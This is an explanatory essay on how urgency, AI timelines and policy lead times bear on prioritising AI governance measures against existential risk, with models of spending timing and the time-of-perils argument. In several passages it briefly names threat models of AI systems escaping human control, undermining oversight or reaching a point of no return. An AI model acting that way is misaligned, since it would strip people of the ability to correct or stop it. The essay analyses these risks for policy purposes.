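# How timing and urgency should figure in prioritising AI governance interventions against existential risk

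## What it means to weigh urgency in choosing AI governance measures

AI governance covers the rules, institutions and decisions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Some of its supporters want it above all to lower existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. They can choose among several kinds of governance intervention, which work at very different speeds.

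Suppose a charitable foundation has money for one project. It could help officials draft an emergency rule that makes AI companies report dangerous capabilities, which might take months. It could back a national law, which takes years, or lay the groundwork for a treaty, which takes years to decades. It could fund a citizens' assembly, in which randomly selected residents hear evidence, debate it and make recommendations, which would take about a year. Or it could fund a campaign of moral persuasion to change what people regard as right, though nobody can say in advance how long that would take. If the foundation believes that AI is advancing fast, it has to decide how much that belief should favour the reporting rule over the other options.

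### A disputed risk

The choice matters this much only if AI could cause an existential catastrophe, and experts disagree about whether it could. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four routes to catastrophe: people lose control of AI systems whose goals conflict with theirs, malicious users build weapons with AI's help, great powers go to war over the technology, or an authoritarian regime uses it to make its rule permanent. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that has long warned of extinction. They regard loss of control as the default result if companies soon build superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people in every strategically relevant activity, because developers don't understand how such systems work internally and have no robust way to steer them.

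Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that opinion is split. They write that loss of control requires AI systems with the capabilities to undermine human control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Experts who find extinction implausible argue that AI will never acquire the capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen rejects the case for existential risk altogether, in an argument that *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs premise by premise. He holds that the claims are unfalsifiable, and that they contradict themselves by imagining a machine able to destroy the world yet so limited that a coding bug derails it. The charge of contradiction applies only to some scenarios, since war and deliberate misuse do not require such a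 machine.

Other critics doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself in an "intelligence explosion". *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) lists their reasons: weak support for the assumed growth rates, bottlenecks in computing power and in the physical world, and limits on how far a system can improve its own design. Someone who accepts these objections can still think advanced AI is very dangerous, but will think there is more time to prepare. This is a disagreement about urgency, which the usual method of setting priorities handles badly.

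### A test without a clock

Many funders who try to do the most good per dollar rank problems by importance, tractability and neglectedness. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving created the test, and 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives each factor an exact meaning. (80,000 Hours advises people on careers, and uses the names scale and solvability for the first two.) Importance is how much better the world would be if people solved the whole problem. Tractability is the fraction of the remaining problem that a doubling of effort would solve. Neglectedness depends on how many people or dollars already go towards it, and fewer is better, because early workers take the best opportunities first. The factors multiply:

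good done per extra worker = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ % increase in effort) × (% increase in effort ÷ extra worker)

The middle terms cancel. To simplify the arithmetic, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two more points mean ten times the value, and adds the scores. For example, a problem scores 28 if solving it would cut extinction risk by 1% (14 points), doubling the effort would solve 1% of it (4 points), and ten people work on it now (10 points). Ten more people would lower the risk by 0.01%, so one more person would lower it by 0.001%.

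That calculation gives the same result whether the ten people have three years to finish or thirty. Users can adjust for time themselves, for example through neglectedness or tractability. A problem with a distant deadline will attract other workers later, so it is less neglected than it looks today; 80,000 Hours acknowledges this difficulty but has no general way to handle it. A deadline can also lower tractability, since blocking an industry that barely exists is easier than dismantling a mature one. Either adjustment is reasonable, but users have to remember to make it, and those who make both may count the same deadline twice.

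The test compares problems, but the foundation's five options all address the same problem, so they barely differ in importance or neglectedness as the test defines them. The choice therefore depends almost entirely on tractability, which for a single measure includes whether it can take effect in time to make a difference.

### Urgency and importance

Importance is how much is at stake, and urgency is how quickly the value of acting falls as people wait. The Sun's eventual expansion is extremely important because it will end life on Earth, and yet nobody needs to act on it this century. Before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a deepfake video falsely showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. This was less important, since it concerned one election in one country, but more urgent, since a correction a week after the vote would have been useless.

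Expert ratings often blend how soon a harm could occur with how large it would be. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks over several rounds, letting them revise their ratings after seeing one another's reasons. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm in the five years to late 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as before. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far below extinction. Because the ratings covered only those five years, a disaster that could not happen before 2031 would score low however large it was.

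The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report from a project led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, treats urgency and potential consequences as separate dimensions. It measures urgency by how much harm is already occurring, how fast that harm spreads, and how long people have to intervene effectively. Potential consequences depend on the harm's reach, duration and reversibility. The two dimensions give four combinations, each with its own response.

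| Urgency | Potential consequences | Priority | What that involves |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Relatively localised | Rapid response | Incident reports, coordination among platforms, warnings and remedies for those affected |
| Lower, with effects that build up gradually | Widespread | Long-term monitoring and early adjustment | Tracking effects across groups and occupations; changes to training, job support and teaching |
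| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Safeguards before deployment | Tests for dangerous capabilities, restriction or postponement of use, means of human takeover and rollback |
| Lower | Localised and easy to correct | Routine management | Quality checks, human review, user feedback, periodic reassessment |

The scheme ranks situations by qualitative judgement, without numerical thresholds, and the same kind of risk can move from one row to another as capabilities spread or safeguards improve. Existential risk is hard to place in it because the three ingredients of urgency can imply different rankings. Fraud and cyberattacks cause harm every day, and the World Internet Conference counts misuse among the most pressing present concerns, while recommending "forward-looking assessment" for catastrophic and existential risks. Extinction by definition has no record of past incidents, so judging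 urgency by harm so far puts it low, while judging by the time left to intervene may put it at the top. The World Internet Conference leans towards the second approach where advances could lead towards superintelligence, asking for particular emphasis on safeguards before deployment.

The third row also suggests that urgency is not the same as speed. Its response is careful testing and a working means of shutdown, which people must build in advance. High urgency is a reason to start early, but not necessarily to start with the quickest measure available.

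### Timelines, windows and lead times

An *AI timeline* is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of capability, and the best ones assign probabilities to a range of dates. The level is often artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work, or transformative AI, which could change civilisation drastically, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Forecasters base timelines on historical trends, expert judgement and models of the computing power such AI would need. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review, treats timelines as a "strategic parameter", a feature of the world that helps determine which interventions are viable.

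The *window for action* is the period in which people can still adopt a given measure and have it reduce the risk. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) defines the window more narrowly, as opening when there is credible evidence of dangerous capabilities and closing when someone deploys them, and conjectures that it is shorter than the time past arms treaties took. The narrower definition makes sense if governments will not act without such evidence.

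The *point of no return* is the moment after which nobody can prevent the bad outcome. In *The date of AI Takeover*, Kokotajlo dates it to the day people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly, which may come years before AI holds any political power. In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still contained, but nobody knows how to make it safe, rivals are about to build their own, and too little time remains to persuade them to stop. In another, narrow AI systems earn so much money that political opposition to any slowdown becomes too strong. Kokotajlo allows that people's influence over AI risk may decline over several years, in which case a single date is only a convenient approximation.

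*Lead time* is the time from starting work on a measure to its having an effect. For a law, this includes drafting and enforcement as well as the bill's time in the legislature. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) compares the gap between proposal and enactment in the United States with the fewer than 100 days between the launches of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The comparison is a little loose, because a well-drafted law can cover many successive models. The relevant deadline is when the window for action closes.

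An invented case shows how the four fit together.

1. Year 0: the foundation starts to fund work on a law that limits the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model.
2. Year 2: a company trains a model that can do most AI research by itself, and its tests give the first credible evidence of danger.
3. Year 3: thieves copy the model and run it on small computer clusters that no regulator tracks. For this law, that is the point of no return.
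4. Year 4: the law takes effect.
5. Year 6: AGI arrives.

The AI timeline is six years, the window is three and the lead time is four, so the law takes effect two years before AGI but one year after the window closes. If the foundation had waited for the evidence in year 2, it would have had one year to do four years of work. The assembly would have finished in year 1, but it could only have made recommendations, and any law that followed would have had its own lead time. A reporting rule would have been in force within months and might have alerted officials to the model in year 2, but a report only helps if somebody has the power to act on it.

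The third step is more plausible than it may seem. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while a single cluster of a few chips can run it afterwards, and that no known method lets one state verify that another has deleted every copy. Limits on computing power also weaken on their own, because better methods reduce the computing needed for a given capability. Estimates of that reduction range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Over three years, that is a factor of 27 at the low end and 216,000 at the high end, so the same law could stay useful for a long time or a very short one.

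Barnett lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose the option to restrain AI. He judges that five would be almost impossible to reverse, including the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, and that six would be difficult to reverse. The other four, such as states refusing inspections, are reversible. Different measures therefore have different windows, and some windows can reopen. Others may keep shrinking after a measure is in place. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreement between two rival powers and shows that as computing power grows, a secret breakout catches up with the frozen frontier sooner, leaving less time to respond. In one worked example, the agreement can hold only through month 18.9.

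Barnett wants governments to act early because nobody can see these thresholds in advance. But governments that cannot see a threshold also cannot tell how early is early enough, and the same reasoning would have supported action at almost any past date. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers may entrench measures that do not work if they move too soon, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. Barnett's argument is most persuasive for steps that cost little and keep later choices open, and most of his recommendations fit that description, such as tracking where AI chips go and reporting on capabilities.

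The foundation can roughly value each option by multiplying the chance that it takes effect in time by how much it would then reduce the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that the reporting rule has a 90% chance of being in time and would cut existential risk by 0.1 percentage points, while the treaty has a 10% chance and would cut it by 2 points. The rule is then worth 0.09 points and the treaty 0.2. Although the treaty will probably be late, it is worth more than the rule unless its chance of being in time drops below 4.5%. The options also interact. If the rule bought enough time to raise the treaty's chance from 10% to 15%, that would add 0.1 points, more than the rule's direct effect, provided that someone was also funding the treaty.

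Real figures for such a calculation have to come from several kinds of evidence. Theoretical arguments and models identify when acting quickly is worthwhile, forecasts and expert surveys indicate how much time there may be, and scenario estimates compare what a plan achieves if AI comes early with what it achieves if AI comes late. Persuasion experiments measure whether appeals change minds and policy preferences, reports from citizens' assemblies show what deliberation can produce and how fast, and past laws, treaties and moral campaigns show how long such efforts take.

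## Theoretical arguments: does the present matter more than later periods?

If existential risk were the same in every century, however high, people alive today would have little more reason to act than people alive in 2300. Those who want to prioritise existential risk now therefore usually also claim that humanity is living through what the astronomer Carl Sagan named the "time of perils". On this view, technology has given people the means to destroy themselves before they have learned to control it, but they will be much safer if they survive the dangerous period. The philosopher Toby Ord holds a version of this view and puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

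### Why the level of risk cancels out

The philosopher David Thorstad worked out how much depends on this claim. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, took a simple model from Ord and Thomas Adamczewski, and he developed the argument in *High risk, low reward*. He assumes that every century of human existence has the same value v, that every century carries the same risk r of catastrophe, and that the catastrophe is extinction. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the future is

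V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose that a measure cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later centuries as they were.

1. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r.
2. Survivors gain this century, worth v, and the future after it, worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r.
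3. The measure therefore gains f × r × v/r = f × v.

The risk r cancels out. With r at 20% and f at 10%, the chance of survival rises from 80% to 82%. Survival is worth five centuries, so the gain is 2% of that, or a tenth of a century. With r at 2%, the chance rises by only 0.2 percentage points, but survival is worth fifty centuries, so the gain is again a tenth of a century. When the risk is higher, the measure removes more risk this century, but humanity is also more likely to lose soon afterwards what the measure saved.

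Thorstad tries several changes that might raise the figure. If each century is worth more than the last, the gain at 20% risk is half a century's value when value grows linearly and 4.5 centuries' value when it grows with the square of time. If the measure cuts risk by 10% in every future century, the gain is five-ninths of a century's value. All these gains shrink as the risk rises, so people who think the risk is high have a weaker case for reducing it than people who think it is low.

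The picture changes only if the risk later falls. Let this century carry a 20% risk and every later century 0.1%. Surviving this century is then worth 1,000 centuries instead of five, and the same 2-point improvement gains 20 centuries, which is 200 times as much as before. The size of the gain depends on how long the perils last and how safe the world becomes. If risk stays at 20% per century until the perils end, a 10% cut in this century's risk gains this many centuries of value:

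| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 1 century | 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 20 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 200 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

The figures for two centuries and longer are Thorstad's, and those for one century follow from his formula. He compares a person who faces a 20% daily risk of death for one weekend with a person who faces it for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and does better to enjoy the remaining days.

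Thorstad argues against the idea that existential risk vastly outranks problems such as poverty, but the same arithmetic applies to timing. If the risk is a constant 20% per century, cutting next century's risk by a tenth is worth 0.08 of a century today, because humanity has an 80% chance of surviving until then. The same cut this century is worth 0.1, only a quarter more. If the risk falls to 0.1% per century after this one, the later cut is still worth 0.08 of a century, but the earlier cut is worth 20 centuries, or 250 times as much.

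That advantage applies to the whole perilous period, though, not especially to its start. Humanity has to survive every year of it, so the overall chance of survival is the product of the chances for each year. If the years are equally risky, cutting one year's risk by a given fraction raises the overall chance by the same factor whether that year is early or late. With a 2% risk in each of ten years, an emergency order that removes a fifth of the risk in every year raises the chance of survival by 3.4 percentage points. A treaty that removes nine-tenths of the risk, but only in the last three years, raises it by 4.6 points. The order would do better if most of the danger came early, or if the treaty's effect fell well short of nine-tenths. So even someone who accepts the time of perils hypothesis needs to know how the risk is spread within it.

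### Will the risk fall?

Pessimists think existential risk is high because technology has become so destructive. Future technology will be more powerful still, so in *High risk, low reward* Thorstad asks why the risk should fall. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, becoming more united and patient. Thorstad doubts this would be enough. If a country with 5% of the world's people came to act for everybody, it would care about twenty times as many lives, but the argument needs risk to fall by much more than a factor of twenty. A government much more patient than its voters would probably lose office. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but Ord puts all natural risks at about one in ten thousand per century. Thorstad doubts that a small colony on Mars would be safe from a superintelligent machine able to control the Earth.

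In a footnote, he sets aside the argument that matters most here, that advanced AI might end the time of perils by managing the other risks, as too large for one paper. Commenting on *Summary* (Harris, 2023), which condensed the paper for the Effective Altruism Forum, Larks objected that this was the main reason most people believed in the time of perils. Jeremy Gillen argued that an AI whose goals match people's should permanently reduce other existential risks. Wei Dai added that once technology nears its limits, there will be no more unexpected inventions, and a civilisation could build defences against every known threat. A lasting risk of 10% per century would then require a threat with no affordable defence, which Wei Dai thought perhaps 20% likely.

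The commenter titotal replied that if an aligned AI permanently halved the risk, from 20% to 10% per century, the value of the future would rise only from four centuries to nine. To produce values as large as those in the lower rows of the table, AI would have to nearly eliminate existential risk and keep it that low for hundreds of centuries. Gerald Monroe, a software engineer who works in AI, doubted that AI would reduce the risk that far in the first place, because the danger of AI systems escaping control might recur for as long as they outmatch people.

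Nobody has settled this, and it may be impossible to settle in advance. But the case for acting now does not need the time of perils to be likely. If there is a 5% chance that risk falls to 0.1% per century after this one, and a 95% chance that it stays constant at 20%, the 10% cut is worth about 1.1 centuries, eleven times its value under constant risk alone. Almost all of that value comes from the 5% chance, which will bother anyone who distrusts arguments based on small probabilities of enormous gains.

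In the AI version of the argument, the perils are also shorter. If aligned AI ends them within a decade or two, the relevant column of the table is the first, or one that would lie to its left. Rapid AI progress would then be a reason to act soon. If AI instead only adds a new permanent danger, rapid progress brings forward a worse version of Thorstad's constant-risk world, and the far future gives much less reason to concentrate on the present.

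### Growth that buys safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give an economic reason to expect risk to fall, and reach a conclusion that is awkward for people who want to slow technology down. They plot the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, against the date. The area under that curve is the cumulative risk X, and the chance that humanity never suffers such a catastrophe is e^(−X). Long-term survival is possible only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough to keep the area finite.

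If the hazard depends on the level of technology, faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level without raising the hazard there, so total risk falls. Permanent stagnation is the worst case, since any constant hazard, however small, eventually produces a catastrophe. A world sent back to 1924 might be safer for a while, but it would have to go through the last century's nuclear standoffs again.

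Wealth strengthens the effect. In the model, a society with technology A could consume the amount A, but it chooses a fraction x and gives up the rest for safety:

hazard = constant × A^α × x^β, with β greater than α, α above 0 and β above 1

A poor society sets x at 1, because extra consumption is worth a great deal to it, and the hazard rises as technology advances. A rich society gets less from extra consumption and has more to lose, so it gives up a growing share and the hazard comes down. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call the resulting hump an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the curve some economists use to describe pollution as countries grow richer. The hazard falls fast enough for survival only if extra consumption loses its value quickly. (In the standard formula for utility, the parameter γ has to exceed 1, which fits the evidence they cite.)

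In their simulation, the hazard is 0.1% a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and the chance of survival is about 65%. A sudden ten-year leap in technology lets humanity skip a decade of risk, but even under favourable assumptions this raises the chance of survival by only about 0.7 percentage points.

Thorstad criticised an earlier draft for treating consumption as the source of risk, whereas the worst dangers come from technology. In the 2024 version, technology raises the hazard directly, which answers that objection but not his other one, that real societies make poor choices about safety. Safety is a global public good, so each country would like the others to pay for it, and most of the benefit goes to people who cannot vote yet.

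Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure would overturn their result. In their example, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule regardless of technology, so that the hazard at time t is A divided by (1 + t)². The cumulative risk is finite if A grows more slowly than 1 + t, but if an acceleration makes A grow as a higher power of 1 + t, the cumulative risk becomes infinite and the chance of survival drops to zero.

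AI governance resembles this example more than the main model. Treaty conferences do not meet more often because AI companies have shortened their release cycles. The main result also concerns an acceleration of all technology together, so it does not cover AI advancing faster than the defences against it. And it assumes that danger comes from living at a given level of technology. If the danger comes from developing something new, as in most accounts of people losing control of AI, the effect of speed is ambiguous. Going faster makes no difference if each invention carries a fixed risk, but it makes things worse if simultaneous experiments add to one another's danger and policy does not compensate.

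So the model gives little support for hurrying AI and doesn't by itself determine the best date for launching it, but it does count against broad and permanent restraint. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say they are not arguing against regulation, since stricter regulation is one of the main ways growth lowers risk in their model. They favour well-targeted measures that do little to slow general progress. The foundation's reporting rule would easily meet those criteria, but a permanent limit on computing power might not.

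### The hinge of history

In *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and one of the founders of the effective altruism movement, asked whether now is the best time to spend, which is closer to the foundation's question. He defined the "influentialness" of a time as how much good a person can expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly then, instead of investing it. A very dangerous time can score low if nobody can reduce the danger or nobody yet knows how. He concluded that people alive today are probably not among the most influential who will ever live.

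His first argument is about base rates. If humanity settles even 0.1% of the stars in the galaxy, a trillion trillion people may be yet to live, and our prior chance of being among the million most influential people is one in a million trillion. If only a hundred trillion people are yet to live, the chance is one in a hundred million. Raising even this second figure to one in ten would take evidence that favours the claim that we are among them by a factor of about ten million, while a well-run trial with a conventionally significant result supplies a factor of about three. MacAskill thought it more likely that the reasoning had gone wrong somewhere. People easily overrate their own era, and he cites Li Si, an adviser to the Qin court in ancient China, who told his ruler that theirs was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

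Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replied that MacAskill's version of the claim assumes humanity survives, although the period is supposed to be a hinge because survival is in doubt. If N is the number of people, in millions, who live from now on, the correct prior is the average of 1/N over all possible futures, and short futures contribute most to that average. Suppose there is a 10% chance that today's 7.7 billion people are the last. The prior is then at least one in 77,000, about thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion, and evidence with a Bayes factor of under ten thousand would raise it to one in ten.

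The comparison is even narrower for a funder, which can't fund work in the far future. If the foundation is choosing between this decade and the following nine, the prior probability that this decade matters most is one in ten, and ordinary evidence can change that estimate substantially.

MacAskill also extrapolates from the past. An educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms and that slavery was part of the natural order, and would have done more good by passing money on to later people who knew better. Even in 1970 there was little anyone could do about misaligned AI. If knowledge keeps growing, later people will spend more wisely than people today. Mogensen objects that the line between spending and investing is unclear. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting altruists as investment, yet he seems to treat lasting changes in a society's values as direct spending.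 A campaign of moral persuasion could count as either, so the foundation cannot tell from the argument whether running one would be acting now or waiting.

MacAskill thought the strongest consideration in favour of the present mattering more was the speed of economic and technological growth. This growth can't last, because at 2% a year for 10,000 years, the economy would reach 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. While it does last, dangerous inventions should be frequent. In 2020 he thought this singled out the next few thousand years, but saw no good reason to single out the present.

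By March 2025 he took seriously the prospect of human-level AI within three to five years, as he told 80,000 Hours. In his informal scorekeeping, people who reasoned from the mechanics of a trend, such as the early spread of Covid or the scaling of AI, had predicted better than people who expected the world to go on as usual. He also noted that AI models were doing well on tests of machine-learning research, the ability that would let AI speed up its own development. Investment in AI was growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once, so he expected unusually large progress in the next five to ten years. He added that superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, did not share many of these views.

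The point about investment identifies a particular decade, which MacAskill had not done in 2020. It is weaker evidence of influentialness, since much can happen in a period without a grant making much difference. MacAskill had also warned in 2020 that rapid change makes long-term plans unreliable. In the interview he stressed that human institutions would not speed up along with the technology. If the past century's inventions and everything else had been compressed into a decade, the thirteen-day Cuban missile crisis would have lasted little more than a day. He recommends slowing such a period down.

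### Spend now or save

The practical alternative to acting now is *patient philanthropy*, which means investing money to give away more of it later. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) sets out the problem formally, and Trammell discusses it in an interview, *How becoming a 'patient philanthropist' could allow you to do far more* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). He argues for waiting because invested money grows and future donors will know better how to use it. MacAskill calculates that at a real return of 5% a year, money grows 17,000-fold in 200 years. Other funders' impatience is another reason to wait. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) found that in the simplest settings, patient funders spend nothing early on and impatient ones spend nothing later. Because impatient funders are already paying for the early work,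 patient funders do better to keep their money for when nobody else is giving.

Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, questions what a donor adds by waiting to give to poor people, since people given $10 billion today could invest it themselves. The argument is not about AI, and it has less force for existential risk, where there is no recipient to hand the money to.

Short AI timelines weaken the original case more. Over ten years, 5% growth multiplies money by only 1.6, so waiting is worthwhile if a dollar spent at the end does at least 61% as much good as a dollar spent now. If a point of no return comes within the decade, the later dollar could easily do less good than that.

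MacAskill still favours saving, but for a new reason. In *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a July 2026 Forethought podcast episode, he and his colleague Tom Davidson argue that donors who take transformative AI seriously can plausibly expect returns of 10 to 100 times their money. They think donors should spend most of it during the intelligence explosion and not treat the arrival of AGI as a deadline. With a tenfold return, waiting does more good if each dollar spent later does more than a tenth as much good as a dollar spent now.

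The grantmaker Manifund disagrees. Its *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* reports MacAskill's draft estimate that a large donor might give 5% of its current budget before the end of 2029, whereas Manifund would put the share at 30–50%. Its main reason is that future donors already hold their wealth in AI companies, so total giving will grow faster than any one donor's investments. A billion dollars might be half of this year's funding, but if it grew tenfold while annual giving reached a trillion dollars, it would be only 1% of that year's funding. Coefficient Giving has moved in Manifund's direction. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety work in 2024, and has since been giving substantially more and deciding faster because transformative AI may arrive soon.

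Both sides accept spending now if it makes later money more effective, and many governance measures fit that description. A donor with ten times the money in 2030 could hire lawyers to draft a reporting rule within months, but a treaty would still need years of negotiation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper MacAskill co-wrote, recommends starting early on the design of institutions for the same reason. The case for saving the money needed to start a measure is therefore weaker when the measure has a longer lead time.

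## Theoretical models: when do work and money reduce the most risk?

A foundation that wants to act on AI risk soon has to decide what to do first and how fast to spend. It could train people who will be useful whatever happens or work directly on one measure, and it could spend its budget over three years or thirty. Models of these choices lead to very different recommendations, mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how much time remains and how effort relates to success.

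### Capacity first, specific work later

Toby Ord described five effects that make an hour of work more valuable at some dates than at others in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. One of these, nearsightedness, favours waiting, and the other four favour starting early.

- *Nearsightedness* is people's poorer view of threats that are further off. Those who start early may pick the wrong threat or the wrong remedy, or do what others would have done anyway. A lawyer who spent 2014 drafting rules for self-improving programs could hardly have known that leading AI systems would need tens of thousands of specialised chips, which officials could track.
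- *Course setting* means finding out whether the current direction is right. If a foundation is hiring treaty lawyers when a national law would do more good, it wastes less by discovering this in its first year than in its tenth.
- *Self-improvement* covers lasting gains in skill, efficiency or political influence that need little upkeep. A policy institute that learns to write sound technical rules can use the skill on every later bill.
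- *Growth* turns labour now into more labour later. A fellowship might place technically trained people in ministries, where some of them go on to hire and train others. Ord thought an early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred later hours.
- *Serial depth* is the number of stages that people have to complete in sequence. A treaty on AI chips needs a method of verification, then negotiations, then ratification, and extra negotiators can't ratify a text that nobody has written.

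Ord concluded that people should start with course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most specific work for later decades. Nearsightedness is less of a problem for money, influence and supporters because people can later direct them to whatever proves most important. He thought specific research done in 2014 could plausibly be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is real, earns the field academic respect or helps a young movement keep its supporters.

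This advice assumes there is a lot of time. Ord used a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the most eminent researchers. That put most of the risk 25 to 35 years away. The gain from growing a movement depends heavily on how much time is available. At a hypothetical growth rate of 20% a year, a movement would be 237 times as large after thirty years but only 2.5 times as large after five. If new recruits also need three years of training, most of the five-year gain disappears.

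Twelve of those years have passed. Ord expected the best career advice to shift over the decades from movement building, to collecting flexible resources, to specialist work. Someone who now expects AGI within a few years can therefore accept his whole argument and conclude that it is time for specialist work. When a curator featured the essay again on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026, one commenter thought the movement had built too little capacity in the meantime because it had repeatedly pulled people and money out of the projects that made it grow.

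The essay also fits research better than governance. Ord was least certain about serial depth, because his examples from business suggested that work needed to start at most a couple of years ahead. Ratification alone can take that long for a treaty. Nearsightedness is a good reason to postpone a treaty's detailed wording, but a much weaker reason to postpone work on verification, which any wording would need.

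### The case for planning on early arrival

Ord's argument uses a typical date for when a danger arrives, but nobody knows the actual date. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that this uncertainty favours more specific work now. Many people will get a chance to work on dangers that arrive late, but only those already at work can do anything about dangers that arrive early. Early dangers will therefore get less work in total, so an extra unit of work on them should achieve more.

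He derives a precise version from ignorance about difficulty. Suppose a problem might take ten, a hundred, a thousand or ten thousand years of labour to solve, and each is equally likely. Going from ten years of labour to a hundred then adds as much to the chance of success as going from a hundred to a thousand, which costs ten times as much. The chance of success rises with the logarithm of the total work x, so one extra unit adds an amount proportional to 1/x:

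value of an extra unit = probability of the scenario × 1/(total work done in that scenario)

Suppose early arrival has a 20% chance and receives 10 units of work in total, while late arrival has an 80% chance and receives 100 units. An extra unit aimed at early arrival is then worth 0.2/10 = 0.02, and one aimed at late arrival is worth 0.8/100 = 0.008. The extra unit should therefore go to early arrival, even though it is only a quarter as likely, and this would remain true as long as its probability stayed above one in eleven.

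Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute for estimates. He counted AI as coming "soon" if it arrived within twenty years, by 2035, and "later" if it arrived in the fifty years after that. Their median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that current work was 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival as to late arrival, and that the late problem would receive ten times as many resources. Multiplied together, these ratios imply that extra work on early arrival is about 3.3 times as valuable as extra work on late arrival.

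In his second model, work on a problem attracts more work and grows exponentially, so adding 1% to the total today leaves it 1% higher at every later date. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase is worth the same whenever AI arrives, so the early scenario loses the advantage of having less total work. The comparison depends instead on how much work people had already done on each scenario, and the median answer was three times as much on the late one. The early scenario then scores 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the late one about one and a half times as valuable.

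Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The individual answers varied so much that multiplying the lowest ones in the first model gives 0.12, while multiplying the highest gives 153. He concluded only that work on one scenario isn't several orders of magnitude more valuable than work on the other, so an unusually good opportunity in one is often better than an average opportunity in the other. He also suspected that people neglect early scenarios for a social reason. If AI has a 1% chance of coming soon, someone who spends twenty years preparing for it will probably look foolish afterwards, even if the decision was right.

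Assuming logarithmic returns makes sense when nobody knows how hard a problem is, but Cotton-Barratt recommends modelling the difficulty directly when people know something about it, as governance funders often do. If a treaty needs at least five years of negotiation and AGI arrives in three, the first extra dollar for the treaty achieves nothing, whereas the 1/x rule would give it a very high value. The argument for focusing on early arrival therefore applies mainly to measures that could be ready in time, such as the foundation's reporting rule.

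### Turning timelines into a budget

Michael Dickens wanted to check whether short timelines justify faster spending, since people have poor intuitions about compound growth. In Dickens's model, described in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* (2021), donors decide once a decade how much of their capital to spend on safety research, and invest the rest. They know neither when AGI will arrive nor how much research will make it safe. Everyone dies if AGI arrives before they have funded enough research; otherwise, they can spend their remaining money on other good things.

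If the median AGI date is 2050, the donors do best to spend at most 3% of their capital a year. If the median is a hundred years away, they do best to spend nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year, and if it is only ten years away, 5% a year for the first decade. Shorter timelines therefore justify faster spending, as intuition suggests, but even very short ones justify only a moderate rate.

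The moderate spending rate depends on the assumption that leftover money will be useful after AGI. In an earlier version of the model, that money had no value, and the best rate was much higher, at times the whole remaining budget. Anyone who uses such a model has to decide what money will be worth after AGI, and so takes a side in the dispute over patient philanthropy.

A commenter asked Dickens what would happen if the scarce resource were labour. He modelled a case where capacity-building returns 20% a year, the movement has 1% of the labour it will probably need, and the median date for AGI is 2050. The best plan was to only build capacity until 2050, which is an extreme form of Ord's advice. The drawback is that in half of all cases, AGI would arrive before anybody had done any direct work. The plan can still come out best, presumably because such a small workforce had almost no chance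 of doing enough in those cases anyway.

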